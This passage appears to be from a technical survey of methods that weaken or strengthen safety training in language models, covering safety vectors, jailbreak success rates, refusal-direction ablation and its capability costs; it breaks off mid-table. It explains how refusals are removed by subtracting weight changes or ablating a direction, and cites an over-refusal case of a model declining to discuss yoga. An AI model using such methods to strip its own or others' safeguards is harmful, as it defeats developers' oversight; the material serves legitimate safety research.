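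The interpolated models also do things that neither original model does. At λ = 0.4, IFEval replies averaged 6,492 tokens, against 1,174 and 2,091 for the originals. Choosing the longer of the originals' two replies to every prompt would give an average of at most 1,174 + 2,091 = 3,265 tokens, so the extra length must come from some new behaviour, such as reasoning that the model fails to close. Interpolating between base and chat weights could likewise cause faults unrelated to the model's level of alignment.

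### A test with repeated samples

An experimenter can distinguish these cases by sampling about 20 replies to each of several hundred harmful requests at every λ. A judge who doesn't know λ scores each reply 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 1 for a full answer. Let m be the average of all the scores. Then compute

B = the variance, across requests, of each request's average score

W = the variance among replies to the same request, averaged over requests

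B and W add up to the total variance. This can't exceed m(1 − m), which it reaches only if every score is 0 or 1. Dividing B and W by m(1 − m) therefore puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. Three invented models with m = 0.5 would give these results:

| Model | Scores for one request | B / m(1 − m) | W / m(1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches by prompt | All 0 or all 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches by reply | Half 0, half 1 | 0 | 1 |
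| Intermediate | All 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Real models will probably show a mix of these results. With 20 replies per request, chance alone would raise the scaled B of the model that switches by reply to about 0.05, and subtracting W/20 from B corrects for this. The test is not very informative when m is close to 0 or 1, because there is little variance to divide.

A further check is to compare an interpolated model's share of partial answers with those of the two original models, at λ = 0 and λ = 1. If the interpolated model only switches between the originals' behaviours, its share for any request must lie between theirs. If both originals partly answer a request in 5% of replies and the halfway model does so in 40%, it is doing something new. Someone should then read those replies to see whether they are cautious or confused.

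The experimenter should sample at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, because common settings exaggerate switching. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose a model would begin a refusal with probability 0.1 and an answer with probability 0.9. A temperature of 0.6 lowers the probability of refusal to 0.025, and the 95% cutoff then reduces it to zero.

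Judges also add variation. Larsen found that two language-model judges agreed on 89% of verdicts. Even with greedy decoding, between 5% and 12% of requests received different verdicts over five runs, partly because of judge inconsistency. Scoring some replies twice would show how much of W comes from the judge.

Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's 20 replies that received the most common verdict. It can't replace the test, because it equals 1 both for a model that always refuses and for one that always gives a partial answer. However, his results provide a baseline for finished chat models. One of the unstable requests received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply at temperature 1 still matched the verdict from repeated sampling about 90% of the time. A halfway model that switches behaviour from one reply to the next would need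 many more samples per request.

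## Safety vectors: adding and subtracting the change made by safety training

A safety vector is meant to contain only the change made by safety training, without the changes to mathematics, formatting and confidence that a base-to-chat vector also contains. To compute one directly, an experimenter needs checkpoints of the same model from just before and just after safety training, but developers rarely release the earlier one.

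### Safety training as a separate stage

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, avoided this problem by training their own model, with only about three million weights, on an artificial language. Each input contained two task symbols and a string of 15 to 25 text symbols, and the correct output came from applying both tasks to every text symbol. The tasks represented verbs such as "design", and the text represented objects such as "cycle" or "bomb". Safety depended on the combination of task and text. Of the ten tasks used in safety training, eight were safe with one kind of text and only two were safe with the other, so checking for a forbidden word was not enough to identify unsafe inputs.

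The first 100,000 training steps taught the model the language and the tasks. Another 10,000 taught it to output a "null" symbol, which stands in for a refusal, on unsafe inputs while still answering safe ones. Jain and colleagues ran this second stage at two learning rates with each of three methods: supervised training, DPO, and unlearning, which directly penalises the unwanted answer. The table below shows the results at the higher rate, in percent. The last three columns give success rates for jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past the safety training.

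| Method | Safe tasks done | Null on unsafe inputs | Jailbreak: safe and unsafe task | Jailbreak: safe and unsafe text | Jailbreak: unfamiliar task symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.9 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 98.6 | 99.6 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 99.8 | 99.9 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

Capability stayed almost exactly fixed, although "capability" here means a dozen simple tasks.

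According to the same results, the six models performed the task correctly on 5% to 73% of unsafe inputs, which is impossible for most of them if they output null nearly every time. Perhaps the test supplied the correct earlier symbols of each answer, and the models often continued the harmful answer from there. That would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

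### What the weight change does to an input

Jain and colleagues focused on one weight matrix in each of the last two layers. Each matrix is W before safety training and W + ΔW afterwards.

Their explanation uses the null space of a matrix, which is the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero, and the left null space, which is the set of directions in which its outputs have no component. Suppose W turns (x, y) into (x, 0). Then inputs of the form (0, y) are in its null space, and the second output position is in its left null space. Suppose also that ΔW turns (x, y) into (0, y). A safe input of (3, 0) gives (3, 0) under both W and W + ΔW. An unsafe input of (3, 2) gives (3, 0) under W and (3, 2) under W + ΔW. The change therefore affects only the unsafe input, and it moves the output in a direction that W never used, where later layers can detect it.

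The trained model behaved roughly like this. Jain and colleagues computed σ_i v_iᵀa, where a is the input to the matrix scaled to length 1, v_i is one of ΔW's input directions, and σ_i is how strongly ΔW responds to that direction. The values were large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones.

On the output side, the main directions of ΔW lay mostly outside the space of outputs W could produce, but a random direction would too. W maps 192 numbers to 768, so its outputs span at most 192 of 768 dimensions, and a random direction would typically have 87% of its length outside that span (√(576/768)). The better evidence is that the effect was much smaller in a model given more ordinary instruction training with no safety data.

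The activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed two clusters. After DPO, a single direction accounted for 62% of the variance within the unsafe cluster but only 12% within the safe one. Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to the safe cluster, so ΔW had little effect on them. The safety vector in this model therefore acts mainly on inputs that resemble its training data, and scaling the vector changes how strongly it acts on them.

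### Scaling the isolated change

If ΔW acts mainly on unsafe inputs, moving along the line W + λΔW should change how the model treats unsafe inputs while barely affecting safe ones. Jain and colleagues tested this at λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and in steps of 0.1 from there up to 1.5. The clusters of activations for safe and unsafe inputs moved steadily further apart over the whole range. The angle between the activations before and after the edit was always larger for unsafe inputs, and it grew roughly linearly with λ.

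Extrapolating beyond λ = 1 made the supervised model, which was trained with the weakest method, harder to jailbreak with little loss on safe tasks. The DPO and unlearning models did not show the same benefit. Adding the ΔW from a stronger method to the supervised model also made it more resistant to jailbreaks, so the vectors from different methods evidently have something in common. Interpolating from the supervised model to the unlearning model gradually lowered jailbreak success and left accuracy on safe inputs intact.

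Some of these findings also appeared in Llama. No instruction-only version of Llama 2 existed, so Jain and colleagues compared the base model with the chat model, using verb-and-object prompts such as "design" with "bomb". The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B separated safe and unsafe prompts into clusters. In Llama 2, the weight change again lay mostly outside the space of outputs the base matrices could produce, and post-training had moved the activations of unsafe prompts more than those of safe ones. But only the small model has a comparison with ordinary instruction training. Llama's matrices also expand their input, so even a random weight change would lie partly outside that space.

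As λ rose from 0 to 1.5 on the Llama 2 line, the clusters moved apart, as they had in the three-million-weight model. Jain and colleagues did not measure harmful compliance or capability on the Llama 2 line. The claim that scaling a safety vector does not change harmless behaviour therefore rests on results from the smaller model.

### RESTA: a vector made by removing safety

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, wanted to repair the safety of chat models after fine-tuning had damaged it. They too lacked a version of Llama 2 7B Chat from before safety training, so they made an unsafe copy instead. Their method, RESTA, has five steps:

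1. Fine-tune the chat model on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers, which weakens its refusals as a side effect.
2. Ask this model the 550 harmful questions in CatQA, a test that they wrote themselves, and select 100 questions that it answered unsafely according to GPT-4.
3. Train the original chat model on those 100 questions and answers to get an unsafe copy.
4. Subtract to get the safety vector, δ = θ_chat − θ_unsafe.
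5. Add half of this vector to any fine-tuned version of the chat model that needs repair.

Bhardwaj and colleagues assumed that fine-tuning changes the weights by a useful part plus an unwanted part, −λδ, which adding γδ in step 5 should cancel. They didn't measure this breakdown, but judged it by whether the repair worked.

They tested it on models fine-tuned on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code, and on mathematics. Some models had all their weights trained, and others used LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the five kinds of data. Llama 2 Chat itself gave harmful answers 2.2% of the time on CatQA and 1.5% of the time on each of the other tests.

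| Test | LoRA: fine-tuned | LoRA: vector added | Full: fine-tuned | Full: vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 33.6 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA | 18.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| AdversarialQA | 29.7 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| DangerousQA | 7.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

CatQA is an easier test because 100 of its questions were used to make the vector, but the share of harmful answers fell just as sharply on the other three test sets. The method worked less well in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, the harmful share for the fully fine-tuned models fell from 45.5% to 24.1%, compared with 10.2% for Llama 2 Chat. Setting a random 30% of the fine-tuning change to zero and scaling up the rest before adding the vector lowered most of the LoRA averages by about another percentage point.

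Task scores changed little. With LoRA, the Hindi score fell from 41.5% to 40.6%, mathematics stayed at 26.4%, and the code score fell from 15.9% to 14.6%, a difference of two problems out of 164. With full fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 0.7 points. In the Chinese model, adding the whole vector instead of half raised safety to about the level of Llama 2 Chat and kept performance close to the original.

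A study of susceptibility would need to subtract this vector to make a chat model less aligned. Subtracting all of δ from the chat model gives the unsafe copy, and subtracting half gives the midpoint between the two. Every less aligned version would therefore contain some or all of the weight change from harmful fine-tuning. If the experimenter then measured how each version responded to more harmful fine-tuning, they couldn't separate the effect of the earlier fine-tuning from the effect of weaker alignment. A vector from separate safety training, like the one in the small model, wouldn't have this problem.

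### LSSF: filtering the vector

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that a vector made this way also contains a part that lowers general performance. They made unsafe copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by training them on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, and filtered the resulting vectors.

The filter starts from the safe model. Zhou and colleagues ran it on 128 harmful requests together with its own refusals and recorded the outputs of each weight matrix. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions u_1, u_2, … along which those outputs vary most, ranked by their singular values σ_1, σ_2, …. For each matrix they kept the top r directions and projected the safety vector onto them:

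P = u_1u_1ᵀ + … + u_ru_rᵀ, θ_new = θ_tuned + αPδ

They also gave extra weight to the strongest directions. To choose r, they computed each direction's share p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j² and its contribution to the entropy, −p_i log p_i. Starting with the strongest direction, they added directions until the contributions passed a set fraction η of the total entropy. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the contributions are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The first direction supplies 31% of the total and the first two supply 71%, so η = 0.5 keeps two. Matrices whose responses to harmful requests spread over many directions therefore keep more of the vector.

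Each cell in the table gives the task score, then the share of AdvBench requests refused. The first two tasks are topic classification, scored by accuracy. The third is medical question answering, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

| Model and task | Fine-tuned | Raw vector added | Filtered vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, AG's News | 0.86, 0.04 | 0.69, 0.51 | 0.85, 1.00 |
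| Llama 3.1, Yahoo Answers | 0.63, 0.04 | 0.25, 0.33 | 0.64, 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, medical | 0.44, 0.11 | 0.18, 0.91 | 0.42, 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, AG's News | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.92, 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5, Yahoo Answers | 0.68, 0.20 | 0.63, 0.94 | 0.68, 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5, medical | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.34, 0.99 | 0.42, 0.99 |

The raw vector did far more damage to Llama 3.1 than Bhardwaj and colleagues saw in Llama 2. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues trained their unsafe copies on five times as many harmful examples. They also mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data, so there was more to repair.

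Their most direct evidence of lost general performance comes from a different vector. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra safety training on jailbreak examples, which raised its AdvBench refusal rate from 87% to 98%. Its scores fell from 68.3% to 20.0% on BBH, which tests reasoning, and from 81.7% to 35.0% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Adding only the filtered part of the weight change from this training to the original model gave the same 98% refusal rate, with 68.5% on BBH and 81.9% on IFEval.

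MMLU stayed at 69.1% throughout, and the score on school mathematics fell by less than two points, so a loss of ability is very unlikely to explain the 48-point drop in the reasoning score. The model more likely began refusing harmless tasks or answering in the wrong format.

Zhou and colleagues added the filtered vector but never subtracted it. Subtracting it might lower refusal with fewer side effects than subtracting the raw vector, although the filtered vector would still be derived from harmful training data.

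### Negative coefficients

Shahriar and colleagues, who had made Mistral-7B-Instruct evasive about medicine by subtracting an expertise vector, applied the same method to safety. They trained the model with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with the safe one preferred, and tried positive and negative multiples of the resulting vector. They measured the share of test pairs in which the model gave the safe answer a higher average log-probability than the unsafe one.

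This share rose from 53% at λ = 0 to 93% at λ = 1. Results were mixed at negative λ, and the model never became consistently unsafe, even when λ was far below zero.

If the effect were linear, the result at λ = −1 would have been quite different. This can be estimated by assuming that the gap in log-probability between the safe and unsafe answers is normally distributed across test pairs, and that each unit of λ shifts every gap by the same amount. Raising the share of pairs in which the model prefers the safe answer from 53% at λ = 0 to 93% at λ = 1 takes a shift of 1.40 standard deviations. An equal shift in the other direction, at λ = −1, would lower that share to about 9%.

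Shahriar and colleagues suspect the cause is their data, which had three levels of medical expertise but no graded levels of safety. Distance from the trained models may also matter, since the second-order formula derived for Zephyr gives as large an error at λ = −1 as at λ = 2. A negative coefficient moves the model past the unaligned end of the line, outside the range between the two trained models. Starting from the aligned model and subtracting at most the whole vector keeps every version within that range.

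The expertise vectors also affected the model's answers in subjects other than the ones they came from. When Shahriar and colleagues subtracted 1.2 times the medical vector, an evasive reply became the most likely response to 77% of financial questions and 74% of legal ones. The preference for safe answers hardly changed (58% to 57%), while the preference for helpful answers fell from 60% to 49%.

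Combining vectors worked only partly. Shahriar and colleagues combined three vectors to get evasive answers on medicine and finance and expert answers on law. The model behaved as intended on 46% of medical questions, 42% of financial questions and 78% of legal questions, compared with 98% to 100% when it was trained directly for that combination. The vectors interfered with each other, even though they came from separate training runs on separate subjects.

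### Whether safety has its own directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* whether any set of directions in the weights affects only safety. For each weight matrix in five Llama and Qwen models, they took the change from the base version to the chat version and ranked its directions by how much of the change each accounts for.

They then fine-tuned each chat model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful questions and answers. They kept only the part of each update that lay within the top directions of the base-to-chat change, and tested the model again. If those directions were specific to safety, this part should preserve more of the effect of the harmful update than of the mathematics update.

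In Llama 2 7B, for example, the full harmful update raised a harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a 1-to-5 scale. Keeping only the top quarter of the directions raised it to 2.34, and keeping only a random quarter raised it to 1.91. The table gives these results for all five models as shares of the full update's effect, calculated from Ponkshe and colleagues' scores.

| Model | Mathematics gain: top quarter | Mathematics gain: random quarter | Rise in harmfulness: top quarter | Rise in harmfulness: random quarter |
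|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, so they are the directions in which any update has a large effect. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three models, the top directions preserve 20 to 31 percentage points more of the harmful update's effect than random directions do, but at most 10 points more of the mathematics gain. That gain was only 7 to 11 points of accuracy, so rounding alone could noticeably change the share preserved. Even so, the results for the larger models suggest that the top directions are partly, though far from exclusively, specific to safety.

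In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update that lay along the top directions. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Removing the top directions reduced mathematical skill more than removing random directions did, with no clear extra reduction in harmfulness.

They also measured how far the main directions of two updates overlap:

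overlap = ‖Q_1ᵀQ_2‖² / min(k_1, k_2)

The columns of Q_1 and Q_2 are the main directions of each update, k_1 and k_2 are how many there are, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller set lies within the other. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own region of the weights, the largest overlap should have been between the base-to-chat change and the harmful update, since one builds safety and the other destroys it. But the mathematical and harmful updates both began from the same chat model and used the same training settings, which could account for some of their overlap.

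To isolate safety from the rest of post-training, Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models on only the safe answers in a question-and-answer dataset. This hardly made them safe. Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74. The weight change probably reflects mostly learning to answer questions, so its overlap with the change from mathematical training is weak evidence about safety. Ponkshe and colleagues report the same pattern after safety training with DPO.

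Their last test compared the models' activations on 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets and one mathematical dataset. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics. But prompts can share a direction and still be easy to tell apart. For example, if every harmful prompt has the value +1 along some direction and every harmless one has −1, the overlap is 1, yet a single threshold separates them perfectly. Jain and colleagues' clusters and refusal ablation both depend on differences of this kind.

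### The angle between alignment and harmful fine-tuning

If harmful fine-tuning undid alignment by reversing it, the weights would move back from the chat model towards the base model. *AsFT*, the paper that formally defined the safety basin, tests this directly in Llama 2 7B by measuring the cosine of the angle between the base-to-chat weight change and the changes made by fine-tuning on 10 to 500 harmful examples. The cosine is 1 if the changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

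The average was 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ and varied little between sample sizes, so the two changes are practically at right angles. Even if harmful fine-tuning moved the weights as far as all of post-training did, the model's position along the line from base to chat would change by less than 0.001, and the model would lose its refusals while staying at about λ = 1.

The paper treats the value as remarkably low because the cosine with random directions was higher, at 8.5 × 10⁻³. That comparison is hard to interpret, because two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is about 10⁻⁵ for seven billion weights. The reported figure for random directions is hundreds of times larger, so the calculation must have used much smaller pieces of the model or directions that were not fully random. Since near-right angles are normal in such large spaces, the informative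 result is that the cosine is far from −1.

The term "safety vector" therefore covers different edits. The RESTA vector reverses a change made by 100 harmful examples, and the *AsFT* measurement with 100 harmful examples on a model of the same family and size gave a cosine of 7.3 × 10⁻⁴. So a vector made by removing safety from Llama 2 Chat is probably almost perpendicular to the one made by subtracting the base model. Both can make a model refuse more, but a result found with one may not hold for the other.

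The model also tolerates the two directions very differently. The table gives the relative size of the largest change that left each model safe.

| Model | Along the base-to-chat direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen2 | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The paper's proposed training method penalises the part of each update that is perpendicular to the base-to-chat direction. With 10% harmful examples mixed into a topic classification dataset, this cut Llama 2's harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy at 84.3%. Penalising the part along the base-to-chat direction instead had no such benefit. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because, if the cosine is a reliable guide, almost all of a harmful update is perpendicular. The perpendicular penalty would then limit nearly the whole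 update, while the other would limit very little of it.

### How far the findings fit together

Two updates can have a near-zero cosine and still overlap more than chance would predict. Suppose one update maps (x, y) to (x, 0) and another maps it to (y, 0). Both produce output only in the first position, so their output directions overlap completely. But the outputs depend on different inputs, and the cosine between the two matrices is exactly 0. Similarly, harmful fine-tuning could affect the same output directions as alignment training but in response to different features of the prompt.

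The same distinction removes much of the apparent conflict between the findings of Jain and colleagues and those of Ponkshe and colleagues. Jain and colleagues' main finding is that the safety change responds only to unsafe inputs, while the projections in Ponkshe and colleagues' formulas filter an update by its output directions. A change could respond only to harmful requests and still alter the output in directions that mathematics also uses, so filtering by output would fail to separate safety from mathematics.

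The models also differed in what they had already learned. Jain and colleagues began safety training with a model that followed instructions almost perfectly, and it ended up refusing almost perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues measured their vectors from base models, so the vectors include either all of post-training or a safety stage that mostly failed. Entanglement is therefore much more likely in them. But Jain and colleagues used an artificial language in which every refusal is a single symbol, which makes a clean separation unusually easy. Real harmful and harmless requests share far more vocabulary and knowledge.

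LSSF's filter seems to separate refusal from side effects in models with 7 and 8 billion weights, which wouldn't be possible if the safety vector were fully entangled. But LSSF tries to add refusals without losing other skills, which is easier than removing harmful learning from a mixed update, as Ponkshe and colleagues attempted, so both may be right about their own task.

The right angle found in *AsFT* doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues either. Harmful fine-tuning could leave ΔW in place and add a further change that makes the later layers process unsafe requests as safe ones, so that ΔW no longer acts on them. Jailbreaks had that effect in the small model without changing any weights. Nobody has shown that harmful fine-tuning works this way in a large model, but it would explain why refusals can disappear so quickly while the weights hardly move back towards the base model.

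The remaining disagreement is about scale, and a fairly simple experiment could settle much of it. Researchers would take an open instruction-following model of several billion weights with little or no safety training, add safety training as a separate stage, and repeat the projections on both the input and output sides of the resulting vector. They would also measure refusal of harmless requests and several kinds of capability at each λ. As a by-product, the experiment would produce versions of the model with different amounts of safety training and no exposure to harmful answers.

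## Refusal-direction ablation and its effect on capability

Refusal ablation doesn't require a second model or training on harmful answers, so it avoids the main drawback of a safety vector made from an unsafe copy. The weight edit, which hobbyists call abliteration, is small and usually leaves benchmark scores within a point or two of the original model's. Some edited models have lost far more, and a common check for damage doesn't reliably detect these losses.

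### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, called the refusal direction, and tested it in two ways.

The researchers first removed the refusal direction r̂ from a model's activations while it answered 100 harmful requests. They replaced every activation x in the residual stream with x − r̂ r̂ᵀx, which has no component along r̂. Refusal rates dropped, and in Llama 3 8B the share of replies containing a typical refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%.

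Adding the full difference to the models' activations made them refuse harmless requests that they normally answer. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. They chose it from many candidates because, on a separate set of prompts, removing it suppressed refusal and adding it induced refusal. The experiment therefore shows that such a direction exists in each model, not that it is the only one, and they describe the work as an existence proof.

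Editing the weights has exactly the same effect as editing the activations, because the residual stream contains only what the edited matrices write into it.

### Removing part of the direction

A coefficient α makes the edit graded. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, writes it as

W′ = W − α r̂ r̂ᵀ W

Setting α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting α = 1 fully ablates the refusal direction. Suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and one column of W is (2, 1). The column's component along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the edit subtracts 2α × (0.6, 0.8) from the column.

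| α | Edited column | Component along r̂ | Component at right angles to r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | (1.7, 0.6) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |

The edit multiplies the component along r̂ by 1 − α and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. In two dimensions, this removes much of the column. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a column pointing in a random direction would have only about 1/4,096 of its squared length along r̂. Real columns aren't random, but this explains why deleting one direction can leave most of a model's abilities intact.

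However, the refusal rate doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of the component removed. If the log-odds of refusing a request fell in a straight line from 4.6 at α = 0 to −4.6 at α = 1, the probability of refusal would be 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01 at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Zephyr example. The log-odds may not fall in a straight line, because later layers may amplify the weakened signal or compensate for it. An experimenter who wants several levels of refusal would have to measure both the refusal rate and capability at each α.

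### The first capability tests

Arditi and colleagues tested every fully ablated model on six benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science questions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and a 400-question version of HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene). The table summarises the score changes across the 13 models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Average change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
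|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| ARC | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| WinoGrande | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | −2.5 | +3.2 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −6.3 | +1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | −5.9 | none |

On the first five tests, most changes were small enough to be due to chance. The exceptions were Yi 34B and Qwen 7B. Yi 34B lost a little over a point on each of MMLU and WinoGrande. Qwen 7B lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, the latter being 13% of its original mathematics score.

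Ablation lowered TruthfulQA scores in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which a cautious model and an uncensored one might well answer differently. When they asked Llama 3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original model rejected the premise and the ablated one largely accepted it. TruthfulQA therefore measures a mix of capability and alignment. Preference training had the opposite effect to ablation, raising Zephyr's score by 14 points.

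These tests used no chat template, so they are an imperfect guide to how a chat model behaves in normal use. Arditi and colleagues also measured how well each ablated model predicted the original model's replies to 100 harmless requests. Ablation raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.068 nats per token, and by 0.018 in Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 243 harmful examples removed refusal about as completely but raised the loss by 0.078, so by this measure ablation disturbs harmless behaviour less.

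### Larger losses in mathematics and long reasoning

Young's 2025 comparison includes benchmark scores for three models before and after editing with each of three public tools. The "after" columns give the lowest and highest scores across the three tools.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 49.4 | 49.0 to 49.4 | 44.6 | 40.1 to 44.4 |
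| Mistral-7B | 59.7 | 59.0 to 59.5 | 48.5 | 47.6 to 48.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 68.0 | 66.5 to 68.0 | 70.9 | 52.1 to 72.4 |

Each result comes from a single run, and the standard error on GSM8K is about 1.3 points. The 18.8-point drop in Yi-1.5-9B is far too large to be sampling error. The same edit lowered that model's MMLU score by only 1.6 points, so an experimenter who checked capability with MMLU alone would have missed most of the capability loss.

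Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some circuits. The other two edits left Yi's mathematics score about the same, which counts against this idea. However, refusal rates are available only for the edit that lowered the score, and the other two may have removed less of the refusal behavior. Alternatively, the model may still solve the problems but format its answers differently. The test accepted only answers in a strict format, and Zephyr's GSM8K score more than doubled after a small change to its weights.

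Losses were more consistent in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablated a refusal direction in two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in Qwen3-8B and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They tested all four on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond (198 questions) and BBEH Mini, a short version of a very hard reasoning benchmark. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score.

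AIME has only 30 problems, so any one of these falls could be chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall after ablation, independently of the others, 10 or more falls out of 12 would happen about 2% of the time. Three comparisons on the same model aren't fully independent, so the true figure is somewhat higher, but a general loss is still the most likely explanation.

After ablation, some models also failed to finish more of their replies. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B harmful requests, the share of replies that hit the length limit rose from 2.4% to 39.9% with one way of estimating the direction, and to 4.1% with another. Some of the reasoning looped or became gibberish. The benchmark scores come from the model ablated with the second estimate, so endless loops probably explain little of the drop in those scores. Researchers studying susceptibility should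 still count unfinished replies separately, because a judge might mistake gibberish for either safe or misaligned behaviour.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

People who edit models this way often check for damage by giving the original and edited models harmless requests and measuring the KL divergence between their predictions for the first token of the reply. This takes little compute because neither model has to generate text. A small value shows that the edited model starts its replies much as the original does.

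It says little about the rest of the reply. Write P for the original model and Q for the edited one. The divergence over a whole reply y of T tokens is a sum with one term per token:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t E_P[KL(P(·|y_<t) ‖ Q(·|y_<t))], for t from 1 to T

Here y_<t is the text before token t. The usual check measures only the term for t = 1. If every token contributed 0.02 nats, the total divergence would be 0.2 nats for a 10-token answer and 200 nats for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. Much of that could be harmless rewording, but the longer output also gives the model many more chances to make a mistake. This may be one reason reasoning models lose more capability than models that answer a multiple-choice question immediately.

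*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested the check directly. It used edited models selected to stay within a first-token divergence of 0.1 and scored them on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. In the main set of 42 models, the average change in score ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Some losses on individual benchmarks were larger, such as 13.2 points on a coding test for one version of OLMo-2-32B.

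Across all 56 edited models, including controls and repeat runs, capability change had almost no correlation with first-token divergence (−0.03). It correlated with the average divergence per token over whole answers (−0.48), which is the same quantity as the rise in loss that Arditi and colleagues measured. In the main set, this average ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 nats per token, a 70-fold difference between models that had all passed the first-token check.

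The two largest losses in the study were in control models that had also passed the check. A version of Gemma-4-31B lost 21.4 points on average and 53.0 on one coding test, and a version of OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1 points on average.

The correlation is near zero partly because the design limited first-token divergence to 0.1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. A very large first-token divergence could still be a warning sign. The 2025 comparison covered a wider range, but only three models have figures for both divergence and benchmark change. DeepSeek-7B had the smallest divergence (0.043) and lost 1.7 points on average. Mistral-7B had the largest (0.317) and lost 0.1, while Yi-1.5-9B, at 0.248, lost 7.3. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to trust first-token divergence as a substitute for benchmarks.

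### When zero is the wrong value

Plain ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, on the assumption that zero means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that nothing guarantees this. A linear function of the activations is zero when the activations are zero. An affine function also has a constant term, so its zero point can lie anywhere. They write each activation as a reference point plus a displacement,

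v = v_0 + Δv

and measure refusal by the component of Δv along the refusal direction. Their reference point is the average activation on harmless requests. To switch refusal off, one therefore sets the component to its harmless average instead of to zero.

Suppose the component along r̂ averages 10 on harmful requests and 6 on harmless ones (both numbers are invented). The table shows what the two averages would be after each edit.

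| Edit | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
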